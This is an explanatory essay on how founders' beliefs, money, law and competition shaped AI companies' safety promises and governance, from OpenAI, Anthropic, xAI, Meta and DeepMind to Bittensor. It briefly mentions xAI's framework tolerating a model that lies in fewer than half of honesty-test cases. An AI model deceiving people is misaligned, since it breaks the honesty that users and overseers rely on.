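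In its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological weapons, and not to release one that posed a high risk, unless it could reduce the danger. A model met the test for these risks only if it provided a uniquely important step towards a catastrophe, so help that an attacker could get elsewhere did not count. This suited Meta, which released its models' weights, because each new open model from a competitor made its own models less unique. The framework is not known to have stopped a release.

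Musk's xAI made the weakest start. In February 2025 it published a draft that applied only to future models and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the final version in August, a month after releasing its most capable model, Grok 4. One limit in the final version was that a model should lie in fewer than half the cases in a standard honesty test. Musk had said that a truthful and curious AI would be the safest kind, so his beliefs seem to have influenced what xAI measured, but they did not produce a strict limit.

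### Networks that can't withdraw a model

Decentralized projects generally have no comparable frameworks, partly because nobody in them could carry one out. Suppose miners on a Bittensor subnet train a model, publish its weights and then learn that it can help design a pathogen. The validators could end the payments for running the model by giving it a score of zero, but they could not delete the copies. The subnet's owner could change the task for later models, but the miners could move to another subnet or work outside the network.

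Supporters of open weights point to other protections besides outside scrutiny. No single company can secretly change an open model, and individual services can filter what their own customers see. They help against an owner who abuses control but do much less against a user who wants to cause harm.

In practice, some of these networks have people who could intervene. Bittensor's developers can use the three foundation keys to change how the whole network pays for work, so they could quickly cut off money to a dangerous project. If Steeves gives up the keys as planned, the network will come closer to its founders' ideal but lose its fastest way to respond to an emergency.

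### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

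Both sides had a serious argument. Amodei said that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets without a human, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered data into a picture of someone's life. Defense officials answered that Congress and the courts, not a supplier, should decide what the armed forces may do. A company that could veto military operations would hold a good deal of power without being elected.

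In late February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline, and Amodei refused to give way. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. The label also restricted defense contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon, so Anthropic risked losing more than its own contract.

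Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled in Anthropic's favor, finding that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had enough grounds to see continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk covered by the law. The court found "ample support" for the decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering a further appeal.

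Anthropic's competitor xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two concerns, but its contract allowed all lawful purposes and relied on existing laws, technical controls and OpenAI's engineers to prevent abuse. After criticism from users and employees, OpenAI added explicit wording against domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

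This is the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a loss to keep a promise. They had set the limits before the dispute began, and they knew what they would lose by refusing. The refusal also brought some benefits, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart that weekend and employees of rival companies publicly supported Anthropic. But its leaders could not have counted on these benefits when the government threatened them.

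It is less clear which belief they were acting on. Libertarians are at least as likely as effective altruists to oppose mass surveillance. Musk and Altman had warned for more than a decade about AI controlled by one power, and both of their companies signed.

In the same week, Anthropic's leaders gave up a promise that threatened their strategy and kept one that the strategy could survive. On February 24 the company dropped its promise to pause, which it could have kept only at the risk of losing its place among the leading developers. Two days later it kept the other promise by rejecting the Pentagon's terms, which lost it one large customer and put some others at risk.

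### A six-week delay

During 2026 the idea of slowing down spread well beyond effective altruists. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. The signatories wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that evening. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, which sells to all of them, had objected to the idea two days before.

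On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws to require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies, and limits on the pace of AI progress. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

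Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much smaller effect on dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the group's model puts the median delay at two to three days, though he considers this a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods and using existing models while the training run is delayed, so much of the work toward the next advance continues.

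Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the abilities of later models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from Lifland's group and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while they wait.

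These figures come from a model of events that have never happened, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. Comparing them is more useful. A modest rule that applies to every new AI model could matter more than one long, well-publicized delay.

Critics disagree about whether to welcome the announcement. Lifland calls it a step in the right direction but wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to an offer to slow down to 85.

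A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs, which outsiders can't easily check. Another reader pointed to sacrifices that would be harder to fake, such as moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45. They may have risen for other reasons, but a delay that shareholders welcome, or at least tolerate, is weaker evidence of conviction than one they oppose. Amodei could have delayed even if they had objected, since public shareholders cannot outvote the founders.

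### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits, which would change over time, on how far a superintelligence may exceed people, and wanted companies to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes the proposal as one for AI labs to agree on.

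Their reason, which the founders would have recognized in 2015, was that AI should give people more power over their own lives and that competition helps prevent power from becoming concentrated. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI. Under the new proposal, all the rivals would accept the same ceiling, so OpenAI could keep competing.

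A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the measure for such a limit, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and if it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. The industry could agree that no model may go below a certain perplexity until its developer proves that its safeguards work.

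Perplexity is convenient because developers already calculate it, and it tends to fall steadily as models grow. But it measures only how well a model predicts. Two models with the same score can differ greatly in what they can do after further training or with tools, so a company could obey the limit and still build something more dangerous.

OpenAI did not promise to observe any particular limit alone. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a shared limit would solve the problem that led Anthropic to abandon its own pause. But until other companies sign, OpenAI gives up nothing. Anthropic's delay is small but has already begun, so it is better evidence of willingness to give something up for safety.

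### What outside grades measure

For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, independent experts graded eight AI companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that is more capable than people.

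Another group, SaferAI, graded how well five American developers managed risk in 2025. None scored better than "weak". Anthropic reached 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

Anthropic led OpenAI by only two percentage points in one safety rating, and the two companies received the same letter grade in the other. Anthropic's lead would be much larger if effective altruist beliefs made a large difference to safety practices. xAI scored well below both companies in each rating, although Musk has warned about extinction for as long as any of the founders.

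The grades have limits. Reviewers relied mainly on published documents and companies' answers to questions, so a company could raise its score by disclosing more without becoming safer. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI and organized the 2023 letter that called for a pause. Both ratings came before Anthropic dropped its pause and refused the Pentagon's terms, and before OpenAI halted training twice, all in 2026.

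### Beliefs, boards and outside pressure

The founders' beliefs influenced what the companies promised more than which promises they kept. Anthropic's founders feared a catastrophe, and they wrote rules about AI abilities that could cause one. Musk trusted honest machines, and xAI set a limit on lying. Zuckerberg wanted to release weights, and Meta adopted a test that few open models would fail.

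There is less public evidence of what boards did. Anthropic's directors had to approve each change to the RSP, and there is no public record that they or the trustees tried to save the promise to pause. The trust can replace directors who neglect safety, but Anthropic attributed the change to competitors moving ahead, which the trust cannot prevent. At OpenAI, the Foundation's committee can stop a release, but Condon's report describes the 2026 pauses simply as the company's decisions.

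Competition best explains why companies weakened some of their safety promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have different structures and ideals, but they added similar exceptions within six months, both referring to what rivals might do. Promises lasted longer when a company could keep them without falling behind its competitors.

Competition can also support a promise. Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Rivals then become interested in the same practice, an effect he compares to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He thus relies on a market to spread safety, much as accelerationists do, though he also wants laws. This works for practices that attract staff or customers without slowing a company much, so it doesn't work for a long pause.

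Governments have pushed in several directions. Parekh recounts that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. Four months earlier, the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for keeping limits on its models, and in September Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A company that wanted to please Washington in 2026 could not have told from these actions and statements whether to be more or less cautious.

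The refusal of the Pentagon's terms is therefore the one important decision that outside pressure cannot explain, because the government, a major customer and the example of competitors all favored giving in. Conviction is a better explanation. The founders' control may also have helped, since no outside investor could remove Amodei for refusing, but Musk accepted even though he controlled xAI more firmly.

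## Belief against money, law and the wish for control

Conviction best explains why Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, but that was one decision by a chief executive who was free to make it. A company's structure is harder to trace to anyone's beliefs, because investors, lawyers and officials help design it. Nobody can rerun the founding of OpenAI with people of ordinary views, so the next best evidence comes from research on large numbers of companies and from what most AI founders do.

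### Research on founders and executives

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965) that organizations keep features from their founding. He found that the workforces of different industries still differed according to when each industry arose. He thought old features last if they still work well, if people with an interest in them defend them, or if no competitor forces a change.

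OpenAI's founders chose to make it a charity in 2015, and that choice still limited what its leaders could do in 2025. This looks like a good example of Stinchcombe's theory, although he was writing more about the conditions of a period than the beliefs of individuals. By his theory, AI companies founded within a few years of each other, by people who knew each other, should look alike whatever their founders thought. That is partly true of OpenAI, Anthropic and the early xAI.

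From the mid-1990s, James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton followed nearly 200 technology startups in Silicon Valley for the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies. They asked how the founders had originally wanted to choose, motivate and supervise staff. Some had wanted a family-like firm that people would never want to leave, while others had wanted formal rules and job descriptions. *Building the Iron Cage* (1999) reported that the founder's plan helped predict how many managers and administrators a company had years later, even if someone else was running it by then. *Labor Pains* (2001) found that companies that changed the plan lost more employees.

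This is good evidence that a founder's ideas can outlast the founder, but it applies only partly to the governance of AI organizations. A founder can choose a style of supervision without asking anyone, but has to bargain with investors over board seats. The plans were also not political, and many founders described them in hindsight.

In *Political Ideologies of CEOs* (2013), M. K. Chin, Donald Hambrick and Linda Treviño rated 249 chief executives of American companies as more liberal or more conservative, based on their political donations in the ten years before they got the job. Companies with more liberal chief executives did more for social causes such as the environment and local communities. The difference was larger when the chief executive had more power. Liberals also kept up this work when profits were poor, while conservatives did it only as profits allowed.

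The executives made their donations before their companies acted, so they could not have adopted their politics to justify those actions. But a board that already wanted to do more for social causes may have picked a liberal executive. The scale from liberal to conservative also can't separate an effective altruist from an accelerationist, and starting a recycling program is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up control of a company. The finding about power probably applies best to AI organizations, since there is no obvious reason it would hold only for social programs.

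David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 founders and leaders of technology companies for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019). Most favored higher taxes on the rich, social programs, free trade and socially liberal policies, but they opposed regulation as strongly as many conservatives. Few were libertarians in the usual sense. In a separate survey of Stanford students, computer science majors differed from biology majors in similar ways, which suggests that these opinions don't come only from owning a company.

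If most technology founders have the same politics, those politics can't explain why Anthropic differs from xAI, but they may explain something the companies have in common. A person who accepts redistribution but dislikes regulation might give away a fortune and still refuse to let outsiders run the business. Anthropic's founders, who pledged most of their shares but kept their votes, come close to this. However, the survey asked about public policy, not about how founders would govern their own companies, and it predates the move of several prominent technology leaders toward Donald Trump.

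### How money wears down a mission

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to describe how listed companies lose their social commitments under market pressure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Suppose a careful company's shares are worth $100, and a bidder offers $110 because it plans to drop the company's safety work. A shareholder might gladly give up $30 to prevent the harm. But if her decision has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the outcome, refusing the offer is worth 3 cents to her and costs her $10. She sells, and so do thousands of shareholders like her. Directors who expect this may cut the safety work themselves, so that no bidder can profit from doing it.

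Hart and Zingales suggested protecting boards from shareholders, and OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly that. The Harvard chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong people. It calls employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" when they own part of a company that can't operate without them. Startups create superstakeholders by paying in shares when they have little cash. A worker on a fixed salary wants a stable employer, but one with valuable shares gains from risky growth. OpenAI's valuation in sales of employees' shares rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year. Microsoft was also a superstakeholder, as a supplier, and Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut off its servers.

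This theory explains the failure of OpenAI's board in 2023 without assuming that OpenAI's founders were insincere. They could have fully believed in the Charter and still undermined it by how they paid for staff and computers. But the theory is about how commitments weaken and does little to explain why founders make them.

It also fits Anthropic less well, because raising money there increased the power of the trust. The trust became entitled to elect most of the board eight months after the company had raised $6 billion, which the Harvard chapter expected to happen by 2025 at the latest. The trust was slower to use this right, but by the time it did, Anthropic had raised many times $6 billion, and no investor had made the company remove the trust.

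The chapter also describes ways to raise money without creating superstakeholders. A company could sell bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Few investors would want either, so neither could raise enough to pay for a frontier model. Even a small sale would be evidence of the founders' commitment, though, because founders who own shares would lose money if they changed course.

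### Who can ask for unusual terms

Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, studies ways of dividing a startup's votes and profits to put the public interest first. He doubts they work reliably and thinks they are usually expensive. Venture investors want a say over when a startup is sold and may pay less for shares that don't give them one. Engineers may prefer an employer whose shares have no cap on their value.

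The Information found evidence of this reluctance in its database of generative AI companies. Only 4 of 96 startups incorporated in the United States were nonprofits or benefit corporations. Andrew Harper, a corporate lawyer, told the publication that such forms "create friction for investors". xAI still counted as an exception at the time. If the four included OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only one of the other 93 startups had made a similar choice.

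So the need for money doesn't push founders toward these forms, but idealism may not be the only reason to adopt one. Weiss points out that a startup can keep much of the reputational benefit and avoid many of the drawbacks if it claims to serve the public interest without changing who holds power. A noble purpose can also attract people whom a startup could not otherwise afford, as it did for OpenAI in 2015. A founder with no strong beliefs might therefore copy the language of a mission-driven company and the weakest of its rules.

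Some unusual terms may not serve their stated purpose. Weiss gives the example of an investor who owns half of a $100 million company. A new safety feature has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million. The investor's half would then be worth $60 million or $45 million, an average of $52.5 million, so he supports the feature. If his payout is capped at $50 million, he gets $50 million or $45 million, an average of $47.5 million, so he has a reason to oppose it. A cap of $5 million would make him indifferent, and one of $500 million would change nothing. OpenAI's first cap, at 100 times the investment, would also have changed nothing unless the company became enormous.

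Weiss also explains that a few companies got such terms anyway because investors will overlook a great deal to back famous founders. Anthropic's first rounds were ten to twenty times the usual size. OpenAI's founders had the same advantage in 2019, but as OpenAI came to need sums that only a handful of investors could supply, those investors used their leverage to ask for a more ordinary structure.

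In this account, both belief and money can shape governance. Founders' beliefs affect what they ask for, and their bargaining power affects how much of it they get and for how long. This is consistent with the finding by Chin and colleagues that executives' politics matter more when they are powerful.

Anthropic's stock-market listing tested how much investors dislike a public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) suggested that some investors might value the stock at a discount because the company is a public benefit corporation. Five months later, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of stock. Nobody knows what investors would have paid for shares in an otherwise identical ordinary company, but any discount was small enough for Anthropic to accept.

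### What the law allowed and what it preserved

Some features that look idealistic exist partly to comply with the law. A US charity may not distribute profits to insiders, so OpenAI could not give its researchers shares without setting up a separate company. A charity that runs a business with investors must also protect its charitable purpose or risk losing its tax exemption. The partnership agreement for OpenAI's company put that purpose ahead of the investors' profits. The founders may have wanted this rule anyway, but according to the Harvard chapter, the structure helped OpenAI stay tax-exempt.

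Tax law also helps explain why few American companies have a charitable parent. Since 1969 it has generally prevented a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20% of a company's voting stock. OpenAI's nonprofit avoided the limit because it was a public charity, a different tax category. Several European countries have large companies controlled by foundations, such as Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic. Their laws have made this easier, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Europeans are more idealistic than Americans.

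Research on such companies suggests they can be profitable and keep to a mission. According to the Harvard chapter, it helps if the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers. OpenAI has little of this distance because nine people sit on both boards.

Founders often say they chose to become a public benefit corporation because directors of an ordinary company must legally serve shareholders first. Weiss thinks this constraint is overstated. An ordinary company's directors can pay for safety work if they plausibly believe it will help the business in the long run, and judges rarely second-guess them. Founders could also give outsiders a contractual veto over dangerous releases. If Weiss is right, founders don't need the benefit form to act on their beliefs, and adopting it proves little about what they will do. Musk adopted the form for xAI and dropped it within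 little more than a year, with no visible change in how the company worked.

A purpose trust can do more, because it can hold real votes. But the right to sue Anthropic's trustees belongs to the company and some of its shareholders. According to the Harvard chapter, shareholders might sue trustees who damage the business but would be unlikely to sue trustees who let the company release a profitable but unsafe product. Delaware law would have allowed Anthropic to name an enforcer with no financial interest.

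In general, the law does more to explain why structures last than why founders adopt them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could all have started as ordinary companies, as nearly every other AI startup did. But once OpenAI was a charity, its leaders could not drop that status as easily as xAI dropped its status as a benefit corporation.

### How common is founder control?

Ritter (2026) reports in *Initial Public Offerings* that the proportion of newly listed American technology companies with more than one class of shares rose from 7% in 2000 to 48% in 2025.

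*The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) finds a similar rise in a somewhat narrower sample, from about 10% of all listings in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. The recent cases are mostly technology companies with venture investors and a founder still in charge. The leading AI companies fit that description whatever their founders believe.

Investors have had little reason to object to founders' extra votes. Ritter calculates that technology companies with several share classes returned an average of 43% in their first three years on the market, compared with 20% for those with one. The extra votes did not necessarily cause the difference, because founders with the most promising companies are in the best position to demand them. Adams and Ferreira consider the research inconclusive on whether such shares help or hurt a company's value.

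Founders with opposing views of AI have ended up with similar power. Musk at SpaceX, Zuckerberg at Meta, Thiel and two colleagues at Palantir, and Anthropic's seven founders all have about half the general vote or more. Even at Bittensor, one foundation holds all the keys. Anthropic is unusual among the four companies because a separate body elects most of its board.

Founders reveal more about their beliefs by making a rare choice than by doing what about half of their peers do. Suppose that half of the founders who seriously fear a catastrophe would choose a public-interest form, compared with a base rate of 4% among other founders. Learning that a company has such a form would then multiply the odds that its founders have this fear by 12.5. Suppose also that 60% of the founders who think they alone can be trusted with AI would take extra votes, compared with a base rate of 48% among others.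 Learning about the votes would multiply the odds of that belief by only 1.25. The 50% and 60% are guesses.

A founder may want control in order to protect a belief, so the two explanations don't always compete. Adams and Ferreira think researchers have paid too much attention to founders protecting their jobs and too little to founders protecting a vision. They find no evidence that chief executives stay longer at companies with unequal voting rights. They also quote Musk, who defended his demand for more votes at Tesla by saying "I just don't feel comfortable building a robot army here" if shareholder advisers could then have him removed. Musk presents his own control as a safety measure, much as Anthropic does with its founders' control when it calls them stewards of the mission. Any founder can make this argument, so it doesn't help us tell which founders to believe.

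A better sign is whether founders let someone else overrule them. Anthropic's founders partly did, since the trust's directors can outvote them, but Musk did not.

### DeepMind asks for independence

DeepMind's founders had strong beliefs but couldn't build the structure they wanted. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 as an ordinary company with venture investors. In 2011, Legg said he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million, the founders obtained its promise to create an ethics board and not to use their technology for military purposes. Google never publicly named the board's members.

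The founders later tried to separate DeepMind from Google. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) relays Sebastian Mallaby's account that Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion toward an independent DeepMind. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. In 2021, just after Google ended the talks, The Wall Street Journal reported that the founders had wanted a structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI.

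Hoffman's pledge was large for a donor, but it would have covered less than two years of DeepMind's losses at the 2019 rate of £477 million. Google also owned all the shares, so it could refuse any offer. The founders could have threatened to resign, but resigning would have meant leaving behind their computers, their software and most of their colleagues.

DeepMind's founders may have wanted power more than they wanted to limit Google's. Mallaby mentions the criticism that Hassabis's determination to be the person who brings AI to the world distorts DeepMind's mission. Since Google never let DeepMind go, nobody can tell whether an independent DeepMind would have given outsiders real authority over its founders. But the founders spent years on a plan that would have made them less financially secure, which is some evidence that they sincerely wanted to limit Google's power.

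DeepMind has since become more closely tied to Google. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman. DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), three DeepMind engineers said the laboratory was losing some of its independence, though one called the change only a "small step".

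Two other companies show what people from the same circle could do before selling. Suleyman and Hoffman co-founded Inflection AI in 2022 as a public benefit corporation. They got the legal form they wanted, but no charter could have stopped Suleyman and most of the staff from leaving when Microsoft hired them two years later. The company that remained was much smaller.

The other is Discovery Loop, which the scientist Jeff Dean left Google to start in August 2026. It is also a public benefit corporation, and Google will invest in it and supply its computing. Dean has said that it may make decisions that are not in its best financial interests. Google had refused independence to a laboratory it owned, but it was willing to back Discovery Loop, where it had to give up much less because Dean was leaving anyway. Google will be both a supplier and a shareholder, a combination the Harvard chapter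 warns about.

### Comparing the organizations

The table compares what each organization's founders believed, or said they feared, with the governance structure they built and what remained of it by late 2026.

| Organization | What the founders' beliefs predict | What they built | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No person or company controls AGI | A charity, then a capped-profit company under it | A foundation that appoints the company's board; no profit caps |
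| Anthropic | People without a financial stake can stop a dangerous release | A benefit corporation whose trust elects some directors | A trust entitled to elect most directors, and founders with 50.1% of the general vote |
| xAI | Outsiders can restrain a dangerous company | An ordinary company that was briefly a benefit corporation | A part of SpaceX, where Musk has over 82% of the votes |
| DeepMind | AGI stays outside any one company's control | An ordinary startup, sold to Google with a promise of an ethics board | A Google unit whose head reports to Google's chief executive |
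| Extropic | An ordinary company in a competitive market | An ordinary company | The same |
| Venice | A private company that customers can leave | A private company | The same, plus a token without votes |
| Bittensor | Nobody is in charge | A token network with a senate and three foundation keys | The three keys |
| SingularityNET | Many people own and govern the network | A foundation that puts some decisions to token holders | The same, in an alliance that one partner has left |
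| READ-COOP | Users own the service | A cooperative | The same |
| Te Hiku Media | Māori keep authority over their data | An AI program in a tribal nonprofit, with restrictive licenses | The same |

The structures of Extropic and Venice match their founders' beliefs, but this is weak evidence that the beliefs shaped them, because most startups are ordinary companies anyway. READ-COOP's structure matches the beliefs of the cooperative movement, but its founder gave mainly practical reasons for choosing it. Te Hiku's structure existed before its AI program, so its licenses are clearer evidence of the influence of belief.

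The largest gaps are at organizations that needed billions of dollars or had already sold themselves to a company that could spend that much, which supports the argument about capital. Bittensor is an exception, because it pays for work with tokens it creates and no investor insisted on the three keys. Its founder kept the power to direct the network because he thought votes were too slow. Anthropic is the opposite exception, because it needed as much money as anyone but its trust still has most of the power its designers planned.

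### What ten cases can't settle

The organizations in the table stand out because their founders have strong beliefs, their structures are odd, or both, so they are not a random sample. The table leaves out founders with equally strong beliefs who set up ordinary companies and attracted no attention, and founders who insisted on a charity and never raised any money.

Nobody has published how many of The Information's 96 startups have founders with strong beliefs about AI, and that number could completely change how much belief seems to matter. Suppose that three of the four startups with a public-interest form have such founders. If 20 of the 96 startups have them, 15% of the believers chose the form, compared with about 1% of the others, and belief seems to matter a great deal. If 60 have them, the figures are 5% and 3%, and belief seems to matter much less.

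The predictions in the table are also flexible. Someone who knew only that Musk feared human extinction in 2023 could have predicted a charity, a trust or a company under his sole control, depending on whom they thought he trusted. Once the result is known, it is easy to choose a prediction that fits or one that fails. The cases also overlap. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, Musk invested in DeepMind before he helped to found OpenAI, and Suleyman co-founded both DeepMind and Inflection.

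A single case can still refute a sweeping claim. DeepMind shows that belief is not enough, even when founders press for years. Anthropic's investors accepted a forerunner of the trust in 2021, before the company had a product, so people who need capital don't always have to take ordinary terms. The cases can't show how much belief matters on average, or how much of any one structure is due to conviction, advantage or chance.

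A better study would record founders' beliefs before they choose a structure, include those who choose an ordinary company, and follow all of them for years, as Baron, Hannan and Burton did with plans for managing staff. It would need hundreds of startups, but only a few have ever built a frontier model, so its findings would apply more to typical AI founders than to the handful whose decisions matter most.
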